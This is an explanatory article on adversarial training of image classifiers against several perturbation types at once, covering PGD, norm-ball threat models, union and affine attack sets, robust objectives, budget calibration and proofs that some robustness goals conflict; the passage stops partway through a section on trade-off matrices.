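# Adversarial Training Against Several Sources of Uncertainty at Once

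## Adversarial training and why it usually assumes one source of perturbation

Adversarial training is a machine learning method for making a model withstand inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. The developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and fits the model to them instead of the original data.

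Adversarial training requires specifying which perturbations the model must withstand, and most work considers only one kind. A deployed system may face several, including attacks of different types, wrong labels in its training data, errors in its stored weights, and conditions that its training did not cover. Research on withstanding several of these at once reuses the objective, the attacks, and many of the evaluation practices of the single-source method.

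### The objective and one round of training

The standard statement of the goal comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a single optimisation problem:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{δ∈S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution of these pairs, and E is the average over D. The model is f_θ, with parameters θ. The perturbation δ is a list of numbers, as long as x, that the attacker adds to x. The uncertainty set S contains every perturbation the model must withstand. The loss L grows as the model's prediction moves away from y.

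For each input, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation in S that causes the highest loss. The outer minimisation then searches for parameters that keep the average of these worst losses low. If the worst loss is close to zero on every input, no perturbation in S can fool the model, but perturbations outside S still might.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training relies on an approximate search. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

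δ ← Π_S( δ + α · sign(∇_x L(f_θ(x + δ), y)) )

The gradient ∇_x L gives the direction in which to change each input entry to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, α sets the step size, and Π_S moves the result back to the nearest point of S if the step has left S.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and ran seven steps of size 2. If a pixel value starts with a random perturbation of +3 and its gradient stays positive, the first two steps raise the perturbation to +5 and then +7. The third would raise it to +9, so the projection cuts it back to the limit of +8. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the perturbation to +6. Each step updates all 3,072 values in the image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) in this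 way at the same time.

After the seventh step the search stops with some perturbation δ*, and the parameters change once:

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ*), y)

This is an ordinary training step with learning rate η, except that the model receives x + δ* instead of x. In practice, the step averages the gradient over a batch of images. It treats δ* as fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. The next time the image comes up, the search for a perturbation starts again, because δ* was computed for earlier parameters.

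On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack, while an adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. CIFAR-10 was harder, and the adversarially trained network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

### Threat models, budgets and norms

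A threat model defines what an attacker may change and by how much. For images, it usually consists of a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a budget ε, the largest size allowed. The set S is then a norm ball, the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε.

Three norms are common. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of δ, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For δ = (3, −4, 0), the ℓ1 norm is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7, the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the ℓ∞ norm is 4.

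The norms hardly differ for a perturbation with three entries, but they describe quite different attacks for one with 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested CIFAR-10 models at the customary budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table compares two changes to an image with those budgets.

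| Change to the image | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values change by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| 12 values change by 1, the full range | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| Budget | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

The first change adds faint noise to the whole picture. It fits the ℓ∞ budget but is eight times too large for the ℓ1 budget. The second change completely replaces a handful of values, which fits the ℓ1 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget by a factor of 32. Neither ball contains the other, so training on one leaves out some of the perturbations in the other.

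### Why S is nearly always one norm ball

The objective does not require S to be a single ball, or a ball at all. Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ ball because earlier work had studied it as a natural notion of a small change to an image, and they named richer notions of visual similarity as a subject for later research. The choice has lasted mostly because it is convenient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, still cautions readers that a norm ball is a threat model and not a complete theory of perceptual similarity.

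Projection is simple when the perturbation set is a single ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball. For the ℓ∞ ball, each entry is clipped to the range from −ε to ε, and for the ℓ2 ball, any perturbation longer than ε is scaled down to length ε. There is no such one-line rule for a set made up of several balls.

The step also depends on the norm. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found standard PGD inefficient for ℓ1 and had to design a separate attack. At each step, this attack changes only the input entries where the gradient is largest. Adding a second norm therefore means adding a second attack, with its own step size and number of steps to tune.

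With one perturbation ball, the same attack can be used for both training and testing. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of PGD and tested with twenty. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, which made PGD seem like a reasonable substitute for attackers in general.

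They had some evidence that protection would spread to other norms, since their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network seemed to resist large ℓ2 perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh later explained that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST tend to mask their gradients for other norms. The damaging perturbations still exist, but gradient-based attacks miss them because the gradient no longer leads to them, so some of the apparent transfer was probably a failure of the attack.

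Public rankings reinforce the habit of training against one kind of perturbation. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for robust image models, ranks them at one fixed budget in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, using AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four strong attacks. Resistance to ℓ1 perturbations does not improve a model's place in the ℓ∞ ranking. Of the 30 models that Scionis and colleagues collected from RobustBench and the original publications, developers had trained 22 on ℓ∞ alone, seven on some other single norm, and only one on several norms.

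Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Tramèr and Boneh noted that these proofs, like the successful empirical defences, covered one type of perturbation and typically offered no guarantee against other types.

Computation is another reason to train against only one source of perturbation. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so seven steps and an update take about eight times the computation of ordinary training. Each additional attack adds its own steps. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers against 21 attacks. Computing all 21 at every iteration took about 47,200 seconds on average, while picking one at random each time took about 2,400. Sampling avoids most of the computation, but developers must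 then decide which attack to pick, which they don't have to do when training against a single norm.

### What a model trained on one source loses

In *Cooperation or Competition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 separately against each of three norms, then tested every model against all three. The budgets were 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column is the union accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under all three attacks, each applied separately.

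| Trained against | Unaltered images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 92.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 87.5 | 23.8 | 63.0 | 26.1 | 19.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 84.2 | 6.2 | 57.4 | 48.0 | 6.2 |

The ℓ∞-trained model is typical of the field, and its 48.0% accuracy on its own norm looks respectable for its size. Accuracy falls to 6.2% against an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot, rather than all of them a little as in training. Its union accuracy is also 6.2%, so it depends only on the model's weakest norm. The model does better against ℓ2 attacks than against the ℓ∞ attacks it trained on, partly because the ℓ2 budget is smaller. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows perturbations more than three times as long as the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 does.

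The ℓ1-trained model failed differently. It scored 90.8% under an ordinary ℓ1 PGD attack, the kind it had trained on, but zero under AutoAttack, even in ℓ1. Most likely, the network learned to defeat one particular search and gained no real resistance to ℓ1 perturbations, so this result is better evidence about weak training attacks than about transfer between norms. The ℓ∞-trained model showed a milder version of the effect, with its ℓ1 accuracy falling from 17.3% under PGD to 6.2% under AutoAttack.

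These numbers date from 2023, and ℓ∞ training has improved since, but the ℓ1 weakness mostly remains. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images. The best ℓ∞-trained models reached 67.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, and one of these kept 71.1% under ℓ2 and 11.3% under ℓ1. That model scored about 20 points higher than the 2023 model under ℓ∞ and about five points higher under ℓ1, though the comparison is rough because the networks and test samples differ.

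The rest of the collection looks much the same. One ℓ∞-trained model failed under every norm. The other eleven scored between 51.0% and 67.8% in ℓ∞ and between 4.7% and 16.5% in ℓ1, and the one with the best ℓ1 score had almost the worst ℓ∞ score.

Results were more mixed on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. All ten ImageNet models in the study had trained on ℓ∞ alone. Under ℓ1, five of them kept between 34% and 41% accuracy, and the other five kept less than 9%. Training on a single norm can therefore give a model some protection against others, but the ℓ∞ score is a poor guide to whether it does. One model with 45.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ had 8.6% under ℓ1, while another with 46.0% had 36.0%.

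Mismatch can also arise within one norm, when the attacker's budget differs from the training budget. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes models as specialising in the threat they were trained on and degrading under others, and proposes a network that adapts to a range of budgets.

Combining the answers of several specialised models is not a reliable defence against several types of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh pointed out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither. They also cited cases in which more robustness to one type meant less to another, so the sources may conflict.

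### Sources that can occur together

Norm-bounded attacks on images are the best-studied case, but a deployed system can face any of the following, often more than one at a time:

- Attacks on the input in different norms, or by small rotations and translations of the image.
- Ordinary degradation of the input, such as JPEG compression, blur, fog and rain, which Wang, Wei and colleagues list alongside deliberate attacks.
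- Corrupted training data, including wrong labels and planted examples; as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, a defence at test time need not detect these.
- Errors in the model's weights, for instance from rounding to fewer bits or from faulty memory.
- Distribution shift, when the data in use come from other places, times or instruments than the training data.
- For a controller such as a robot's, disturbances to what it observes, to the actions it takes and to the dynamics of its surroundings.
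- For a language model, changes to the text itself or to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training on embedding changes or word swaps did not reliably help against inserted passages.

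## Stating several sources as one training objective

Mądry and colleagues' objective has one uncertainty set and one loss. Before training a model to withstand several sources of uncertainty, a developer must also decide whether the sources can affect the same input together, how to weigh robustness to one source against robustness to another, and whether each source changes the inputs, the labels or the mix of training examples.

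### How the sources combine

Suppose one source allows the perturbations in a set A and another allows those in a set B. The simplest assumption is that an attacker picks one of the two for each input, so the model must withstand their union:

S_union = A ∪ B

Tramèr and Boneh also studied an attacker who mixes the two under a shared budget, spending a fraction β on one source and the rest on the other. This gives the affine set:

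S_affine = { βa + (1 − β)b : a ∈ A, b ∈ B, 0 ≤ β ≤ 1 }

If both sources can act at full strength on the same input, the perturbations add up:

S_full = { a + b : a ∈ A, b ∈ B }

For example, suppose an input has two entries, and let A be the ℓ1 ball with budget 1.5 and B the ℓ∞ ball with budget 1. A is a diamond with corners at (±1.5, 0) and (0, ±1.5), and B is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). Their union is the square with a small triangular tip on each side. The affine set is the octagon whose corners are those of the diamond and the square, and the full-strength set is a much larger octagon.

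| Perturbation | ℓ1 norm | ℓ∞ norm | In the union | In the affine set | In the full-strength set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| (1.25, 0.5) | 1.75 | 1.25 | no | yes | yes |
| (2.5, 1) | 3.5 | 2.5 | no | no | yes |

The point (1.25, 0.5) exceeds both budgets, but the affine attacker can reach it by adding half of (1.5, 0) to half of (1, 1). An attacker who can use both sources in full can add the two whole perturbations and reach (2.5, 1). The set of reachable points has an area of 5 for an attacker who must choose one source, 6 for the affine attacker, and 20.5 for an attacker who can use both in full, which is about four times the area for the attacker who must choose.

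If one ball contains the other, robustness within the larger ball implies robustness within both. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) excludes this case as ordinary single-norm robustness. For inputs with d entries, an ℓ1 ball of radius ε1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ do not contain each other when ε1 lies between ε∞ and d·ε∞.

In high dimensions the union has larger gaps. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, derived the radius r of the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside each set:

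- Union: r = √( ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )
- Affine set: r = ε1 / √( ε1/ε∞ − α + α² ), where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞

With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, and d = 3,072, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union has radius 0.22, and the largest inside the affine set has radius 0.61. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lies between these radii, so a model that withstands every perturbation in the union can still fail under an ℓ2 attack with that budget.

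These gaps are harmless for a linear classifier. A mixture of perturbations a and b changes the classifier's output by a weighted average of the changes that a and b would cause separately. That average cannot exceed the larger of the two changes, so no mixture succeeds if neither attack succeeds alone.

Tramèr and Boneh constructed a task on which this fails for non-linear models. One input feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label about 98% of the time, while many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. An ℓ∞ attack can reverse the weak features but hardly changes the strong one, while an ℓ1 attack can reverse the strong feature but has too small a budget to change all the weak ones. A suitable non-linear classifier has at most 35% error against the union of these attacks. However, an affine attacker can remove all information about the label by using a third of the ℓ1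 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to cancel the weak ones, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

On real images, the effect depended on the kind of source. Tramèr and Boneh tested networks they had trained on the strongest attack for each image. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.1% against the union and 58.0% against the affine attacker, a gap they considered negligible. For ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and translations, accuracy was 65.7% against the union and 56.0% against the affine attacker on CIFAR-10, and 83.8% and 62.6% on MNIST. They proved that this mixture can be stronger than the union even against a linear classifier. On some inputs, a small rotation does as much damage as the largest one allowed, which leaves part of the budget for noise.

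Rotations and colour changes transform an image instead of adding a fixed list of numbers to it, so a sum of sets does not describe their full-strength combination. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, instead applied transformations T_1 to T_n in sequence, each with a strength δ_k from its own full range:

x′ = T_n( … T_2( T_1(x; δ_1); δ_2 ) … ; δ_n )

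When transformations are applied in sequence, their order matters. For example, if a brightness change adds 0.2 to a pixel value and a contrast change halves it, a pixel of 0.8 ends at 0.5 when brightness comes first and at 0.6 when contrast comes first. The inner maximisation must therefore search over orders as well as strengths, and six transformations have 720 possible orders. Hsiung and colleagues replaced the discrete choice of order with a continuous one so that they could optimise it with gradients. The learned orders raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with random orders.

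### Choosing between the worst source, an average and minimum levels

Once the sets are fixed, a model has a separate average loss L_i under each source i. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, described three ways to judge the resulting list of numbers:

- **Worst source:** make the largest L_i as small as possible.
- **Weighted average:** minimise Σ w_i L_i, where the weight w_i can be the frequency with which source i occurs.
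- **Minimum levels:** require L_i ≤ γ_i for every source, with a separate limit γ_i for each.

Three invented models show how far these goals can diverge.

| Model | Loss, source 1 | Loss, source 2 | Loss, source 3 | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| R | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

P has the lowest average loss, and Q has the lowest worst loss. If the limits are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, only R meets all three.

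P is the sensible choice if the sources are accidents that occur equally often. An attacker who knows the model would use source 3 every time, so P's average would be irrelevant. For this reason, Tramèr and Boneh considered the worst case more natural for security. Minimum levels let a developer specify how much loss on each source is tolerable, but they may be impossible for any model to meet, and they can't be used to choose among the models that do meet them.

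The worst source can be defined over the whole dataset or for each input. Dai and colleagues average the error over the data for each source, then take the source with the highest average. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker choose a source separately for each input. This definition is stricter, and it is the one union accuracy uses. The ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model described earlier scored about four points lower on union accuracy than under its worst single norm.

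The worst-case goal also has a practical weakness. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains*, studied a single model that has to serve several kinds of data. They wrote the goal as finding the smallest ε for which every L_i ≤ ε, and noted that this is equivalent to

min_θ max_p Σ p_i L_i(θ)

where the weights p_i are non-negative and sum to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on whichever source has the largest loss. Qian and colleagues warned that one domain with much worse performance would then dominate training. They proposed limiting how far p may move from a set of prior weights q. If p cannot move at all, the goal is a weighted average, and if it can move freely, the goal is the worst case again.

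### Inputs, labels and sample weights

Wrong labels and shifts in the data do not fit an objective in which only the input changes. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, proposed a more general one:

min_h Φ_{Q ∈ U(P_ref)} E_(x,y)∼Q [ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

Here h is the model and ℓ its loss. The reference distribution P_ref is the training data, either as collected or after some enrichment. The ambiguity set U(P_ref) contains every distribution Q within a chosen distance of P_ref. Each Q gives an expected loss, and the disambiguation principle Φ turns these losses into a single number. A pessimistic principle takes the highest loss and an optimistic one takes the lowest. A neutral method trains on one fixed distribution.

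Several familiar methods are special cases of this objective. Label smoothing shifts a little probability from the recorded label to all the classes, and label relaxation lets the target label vary within a set. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the model to do well on the worst-performing group in the data.

| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Stance |
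|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Training data | The reference alone | Neutral |
| Adversarial training | Training data | Each input moved within its perturbation set | Pessimistic |
| Label smoothing | Data with smoothed labels | The reference alone | Neutral |
| Label relaxation | Training data | Labels with at most α of their probability on other classes | Optimistic |
| Group DRO | Training data | Other proportions of the same groups | Pessimistic |

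To handle several sources at once, Hanselle and colleagues split the principle into separate operators, Φ_X for inputs, Φ_Y for labels and Φ_S for sample weights. Each operator can be pessimistic or optimistic, depending on its source. Pessimism suits an attack or a shift that may come after deployment. When the errors are already in the data, the developer wants the model to discount a wrong label rather than prepare for a worse one, so optimism is more suitable.

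A small example shows the effect on labels. An image carries the label "cat", but the model gives probabilities of 0.2 to cat, 0.7 to dog and 0.1 to truck. Ordinary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, is 1.61. Now let 10% of the label's probability be uncertain:

- The pessimistic operator moves it to truck, the class that the model considers least likely, and the loss rises to 1.68.
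- Label smoothing spreads it evenly over all three classes, for a loss of 1.59.
- The optimistic operator moves it to dog, and the loss falls to 1.48, so the model pays less for disagreeing with a label that may be wrong.

For sample weights, the pessimistic operator combines the losses ℓ_g of groups g, whose reference weights are p_g, as

τ · log Σ_g p_g · exp(ℓ_g / τ)

A large τ gives the weighted average, and as τ approaches zero the result approaches the largest loss. If the three sources in the table of invented models are equally weighted groups, model P has the lowest value at τ = 1, the compromise model R at τ = 0.1, and model Q at τ = 0.01.

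Each training batch goes through four stages before a single parameter update: data enrichment, input perturbation by projected gradient steps, label perturbation, and reweighting. A developer can switch off any of these stages. All four act on data, so handling errors in the model's stored weights would require another uncertainty set, defined around θ.

### Making budgets comparable

An ℓ1 budget of 12, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a rotation of 30 degrees have no common unit, but their sizes partly act as weights on the sources. This effect is strongest under the worst-case goal, because enlarging one budget can make its source the worst and shift training towards it.

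One remedy is to pick budgets that do equal damage to a reference model. An ordinarily trained model makes a poor reference because almost any attack defeats it. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) instead used models trained against the attack in question. For each attack and size, they estimated the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack could reach, then chose the six sizes per attack whose accuracies came closest to those of six ℓ∞ attacks. This makes sizes comparable across attacks measured in different units, such as Gabor noise, a pattern of striped patches, for which the sizes came from a range of 6.25 to 3,200.

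Dai and colleagues generalised this idea by defining an attack's strength as the lowest error that any model in a given class can achieve against it. Nobody can compute that minimum for neural networks, so they too estimated the best achievable accuracy through adversarial training.

Much of this setup is arbitrary, since Kang and colleagues had to choose an architecture, use ℓ∞ as the standard for comparison and set a range of attack sizes. The smallest size left accuracy within about 3 points of the 87% reached without attacks, and the largest reduced it to below 25% or produced images that confused people. The range can affect whether a model appears robust. One of their ℓ2-trained models seemed to resist elastic warping of the image at small sizes but not at large ones.

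Calibration also depends on the search algorithm. A weak attack needs a larger budget to do the same damage, so calibration gives its source too large a set, and a stronger attack can later exploit all of it. Perturbations that do equal damage may also differ in how visible they are, how easy they are for an attacker to produce and how likely they are to occur. If a developer knows the real limits, such as the largest angle at which a camera can be mounted, those limits are a better basis for a budget than any reference model.

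### Learning when the perturbation set is uncertain

Calibration requires the developer to know which sets to calibrate. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies what a learner can achieve when given only a family of candidates that contains the true set, such as balls of unknown radius. The learner must come close to the lowest robust error in a class of models, whichever candidate is the true set. The results below assume that this class has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its complexity.

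The easiest families, such as balls in a single norm, are totally ordered, meaning that of any two candidate sets, one is at least as demanding as the other for every model in the class. If some model in the class is perfectly robust to the true set, labelled examples are enough. The learner finds the most demanding candidate for which a model can classify the whole sample robustly. The true set can be no more demanding than this candidate, so the model should also withstand the true set.

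When no perfectly robust model exists, this can fail even for very simple classes. Training for too large a radius may then cause errors that training for the true radius would not, and the learner cannot tell from labelled examples which radius is true. Lechner and colleagues proved that a perfect attack oracle solves the problem. Given a model and an input, the oracle either returns a successful perturbation from the true set or certifies that none exists.

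Learning is harder when the candidates use several norms. The ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of any radius, for example, form four ordered families (ℓ0 counts the changed entries). With as few as two ordered families, labelled examples can be insufficient even when a perfectly robust model exists. The oracle again makes learning possible in that case. The learner trains one model per family and uses the oracle's answers to choose among them.

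For families with less structure, even the oracle can fail. Lechner and colleagues gave an example with two points on a line, −3 with label 1 and 3 with label 0, and models that divide the line at a threshold. An attacker can move the left point by up to a and the right point by up to b, where a + b = 6. Only the threshold −3 + a is robust, and any other fails on one of the two points, which is an error of 50%. No finite number of queries can identify the robust threshold among infinitely many possible values.

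Allowing the model to abstain on perturbed inputs makes this example easy. The learner trains one model for movements of the left point alone and another for movements of the right point alone, and predicts only where they agree. The combined model classifies both original points correctly and can abstain in between, without using an oracle. The same approach works for any finite number of ordered families if some model in the class is perfectly robust. However, the system needs a useful fallback for when the model abstains.

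These theorems concern how many examples and queries a learner needs, but not how much computation it needs. They also assume an oracle that finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists. PGD and AutoAttack can find successful perturbations, but their failure to find one does not prove that none exists.

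## Testing whether the sources conflict

Even if a developer knows every uncertainty set exactly, there may be no model that is robust to all of them. Tramèr and Boneh call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier does better than guessing on average across the two. With two classes, this means that every classifier has an average error of at least 50%, and a model that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%.

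### Why ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness can need different features

Tramèr and Boneh proved that such pairs exist in the data model described earlier, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the features are independent of one another:

- x_0 equals y with probability p_0, and −y otherwise.
- x_1 to x_d each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d.

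With α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02, and a single weak feature matches the label's sign only 50.8% of the time. The sum of all the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. Suppose p_0 is also 97.7%, and the attacker has either an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.04 or an ℓ1 budget of 2. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two simple classifiers.

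| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0 |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the ℓ∞ attack defeats the second classifier because it can push every weak feature in the harmful direction at once. Moving each one by 0.04 shifts their sum by 400, while using the ℓ1 budget on the weak features shifts it by only 2.

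Using both kinds of feature does not help. At these budgets, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks. The proof takes five steps:

1. An ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. Their means change from ηy to −ηy, so they look exactly like the weak features of the opposite label.
2. An ℓ1 attacker replaces x_0 with −x_0, which costs 2. The strong feature now looks like that of the opposite label.
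3. After the ℓ∞ attack on an input labelled +1, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. An input labelled −1 has exactly the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack, so the classifier cannot tell the two cases apart.
4. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and b the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Its accuracy is ½(1 + a − b) under the ℓ∞ attack and ½(1 + b − a) under the ℓ1 attack.
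5. The two accuracies add up to 1 for every classifier. Their average is therefore 50% against these particular attacks, and stronger attacks can only lower it.

The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, such as ℓ1.5 and ℓ3. Reversing all the weak features takes a perturbation with an ℓp norm of 2α·d^(1/p − 1/2). As d grows, this norm shrinks if p is above 2 and grows if p is below 2.

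### What the assumptions leave out

The theorem needs budgets large enough to reverse each kind of feature completely. If the ℓ∞ budget falls to 1.5η, some classifiers can partly resist both attacks, even with the ℓ1 budget raised to 3. The non-linear classifier mentioned earlier does this by taking the sign of

3 · sign(x_0) + (2/√d) · Σ x_i

where the sum covers the weak features. For an input labelled +1, the first term is usually 3 and the second averages 4. The ℓ∞ attack lowers the second term by 6, which leaves an average total of 1. The ℓ1 attack turns the first term into −3 and has little budget left for the weak features, so the average total is again about 1. Taking the sign of x_0 limits the damage, however far the attacker moves it.

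The data model also contains only features that one of the two attacks can reverse. If it had an informative feature that neither attack could change, a classifier could use that feature alone. Photographs probably contain such features, since people still recognise them after perturbations at the usual budgets. Tramèr and Boneh suggested that networks learn superficial statistics that share some of the model's properties, but they did not present the model as a description of real images.

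### Rotations, translations and colour changes

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that small rotations and translations fool image classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh proved that these perturbations and ℓ∞ noise are nearly mutually exclusive in a variant of their data model. They arranged the features in a grid and drew x_0 from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1/α². Rearranging the weak features does not change their distribution, so a spatial attacker gains only by moving x_0 to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

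A model can resist the spatial attack by ignoring the positions where x_0 can be hidden and adding up the remaining weak features, but ℓ∞ noise can reverse those features. If the model relies on x_0 instead, it resists the noise but is vulnerable when the attacker hides x_0 among the other features. The average error is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), so as the number of positions grows, the bound approaches 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

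The proof follows the earlier one, except that the spatial attacker cannot change the sign of x_0. Instead, the attacker first swaps x_0 with a random one of the N positions. One unusual value is hard to detect among N noisy ones, so the result looks almost the same whether x_0 came from label +1 or −1. The attacker can then choose a second swap as if x_0 had come from the opposite label, and the final input closely resembles one with a reversed strong feature.

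For α = 2, N = 49 and d of at least 200, one classifier has less than 10% error under ℓ∞ noise and another has less than 10% error under the spatial attack. Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% when averaged over the two attacks. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) proves that, in a simple statistical setting, no linear classifier achieves non-trivial robustness against an attacker who applies both perturbations to the same image.

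Sources can also conflict less severely, so that resisting one makes it harder, but not impossible, to resist the other. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, analysed this kind of conflict between colour changes and ℓp noise, using the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. For small ℓ2 noise, the worst increase in loss is proportional to the length of g, so robustness requires a short gradient. Colour changes move the image only along certain directions V, so robustness to them requires g to be perpendicular to V. The model must also respond to some direction u that distinguishes the classes, a requirement they write as g · u ≥ C.

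The shortest gradient that meets this last condition has length C/‖u‖. If it must also be perpendicular to V, the minimum becomes C/dist(u, V), where dist(u, V) is the distance from u to V. For example, let C = 1, u = (0.6, 0.8) and V be the horizontal axis. The minimum length rises from 1 to 1/0.8 = 1.25, so full colour robustness makes the model at least 25% more sensitive to small ℓ2 noise. If u is perpendicular to V, the minimum doesn't change. The analysis covers only small perturbations and keeps C fixed.

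### Early evidence on transfer between attacks

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained each network on 100 ImageNet classes against one type of attack at one maximum size. They tested every network against 32 attacks, with six or seven sizes each of ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, elastic warping and an attack on the image's JPEG representation.

Training against larger elastic warps generally improved accuracy on large warps but reduced it on all the other attacks. ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training under ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy under everything else.

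Robustness to one type of perturbation can fail to transfer to another without the two conflicting. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) reports that ℓ2 perturbations of size √d · 8/255 easily fool a model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. For an image of CIFAR-10's size, this ℓ2 budget is 1.74, and the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball along with much larger changes to a few pixels. The model's failure on perturbations it wasn't trained on does not mean that ℓ∞ training made it more vulnerable to them.

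*RAMP* (2024) identifies ℓ1 and ℓ∞ as the main conflicting pair among the three common norms, because ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks move the data furthest from the original images and the two sets of attacked images are also furthest from each other.

### The trade-off matrix

Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned an already ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network for three epochs on each attack in turn and recorded how its accuracy changed under every attack. Each row of the resulting matrix is an attack used for training, and each column is an attack used for testing. Besides norm-bounded attacks, they included semantic attacks, which make structured changes such as fog, blur or wood grain.

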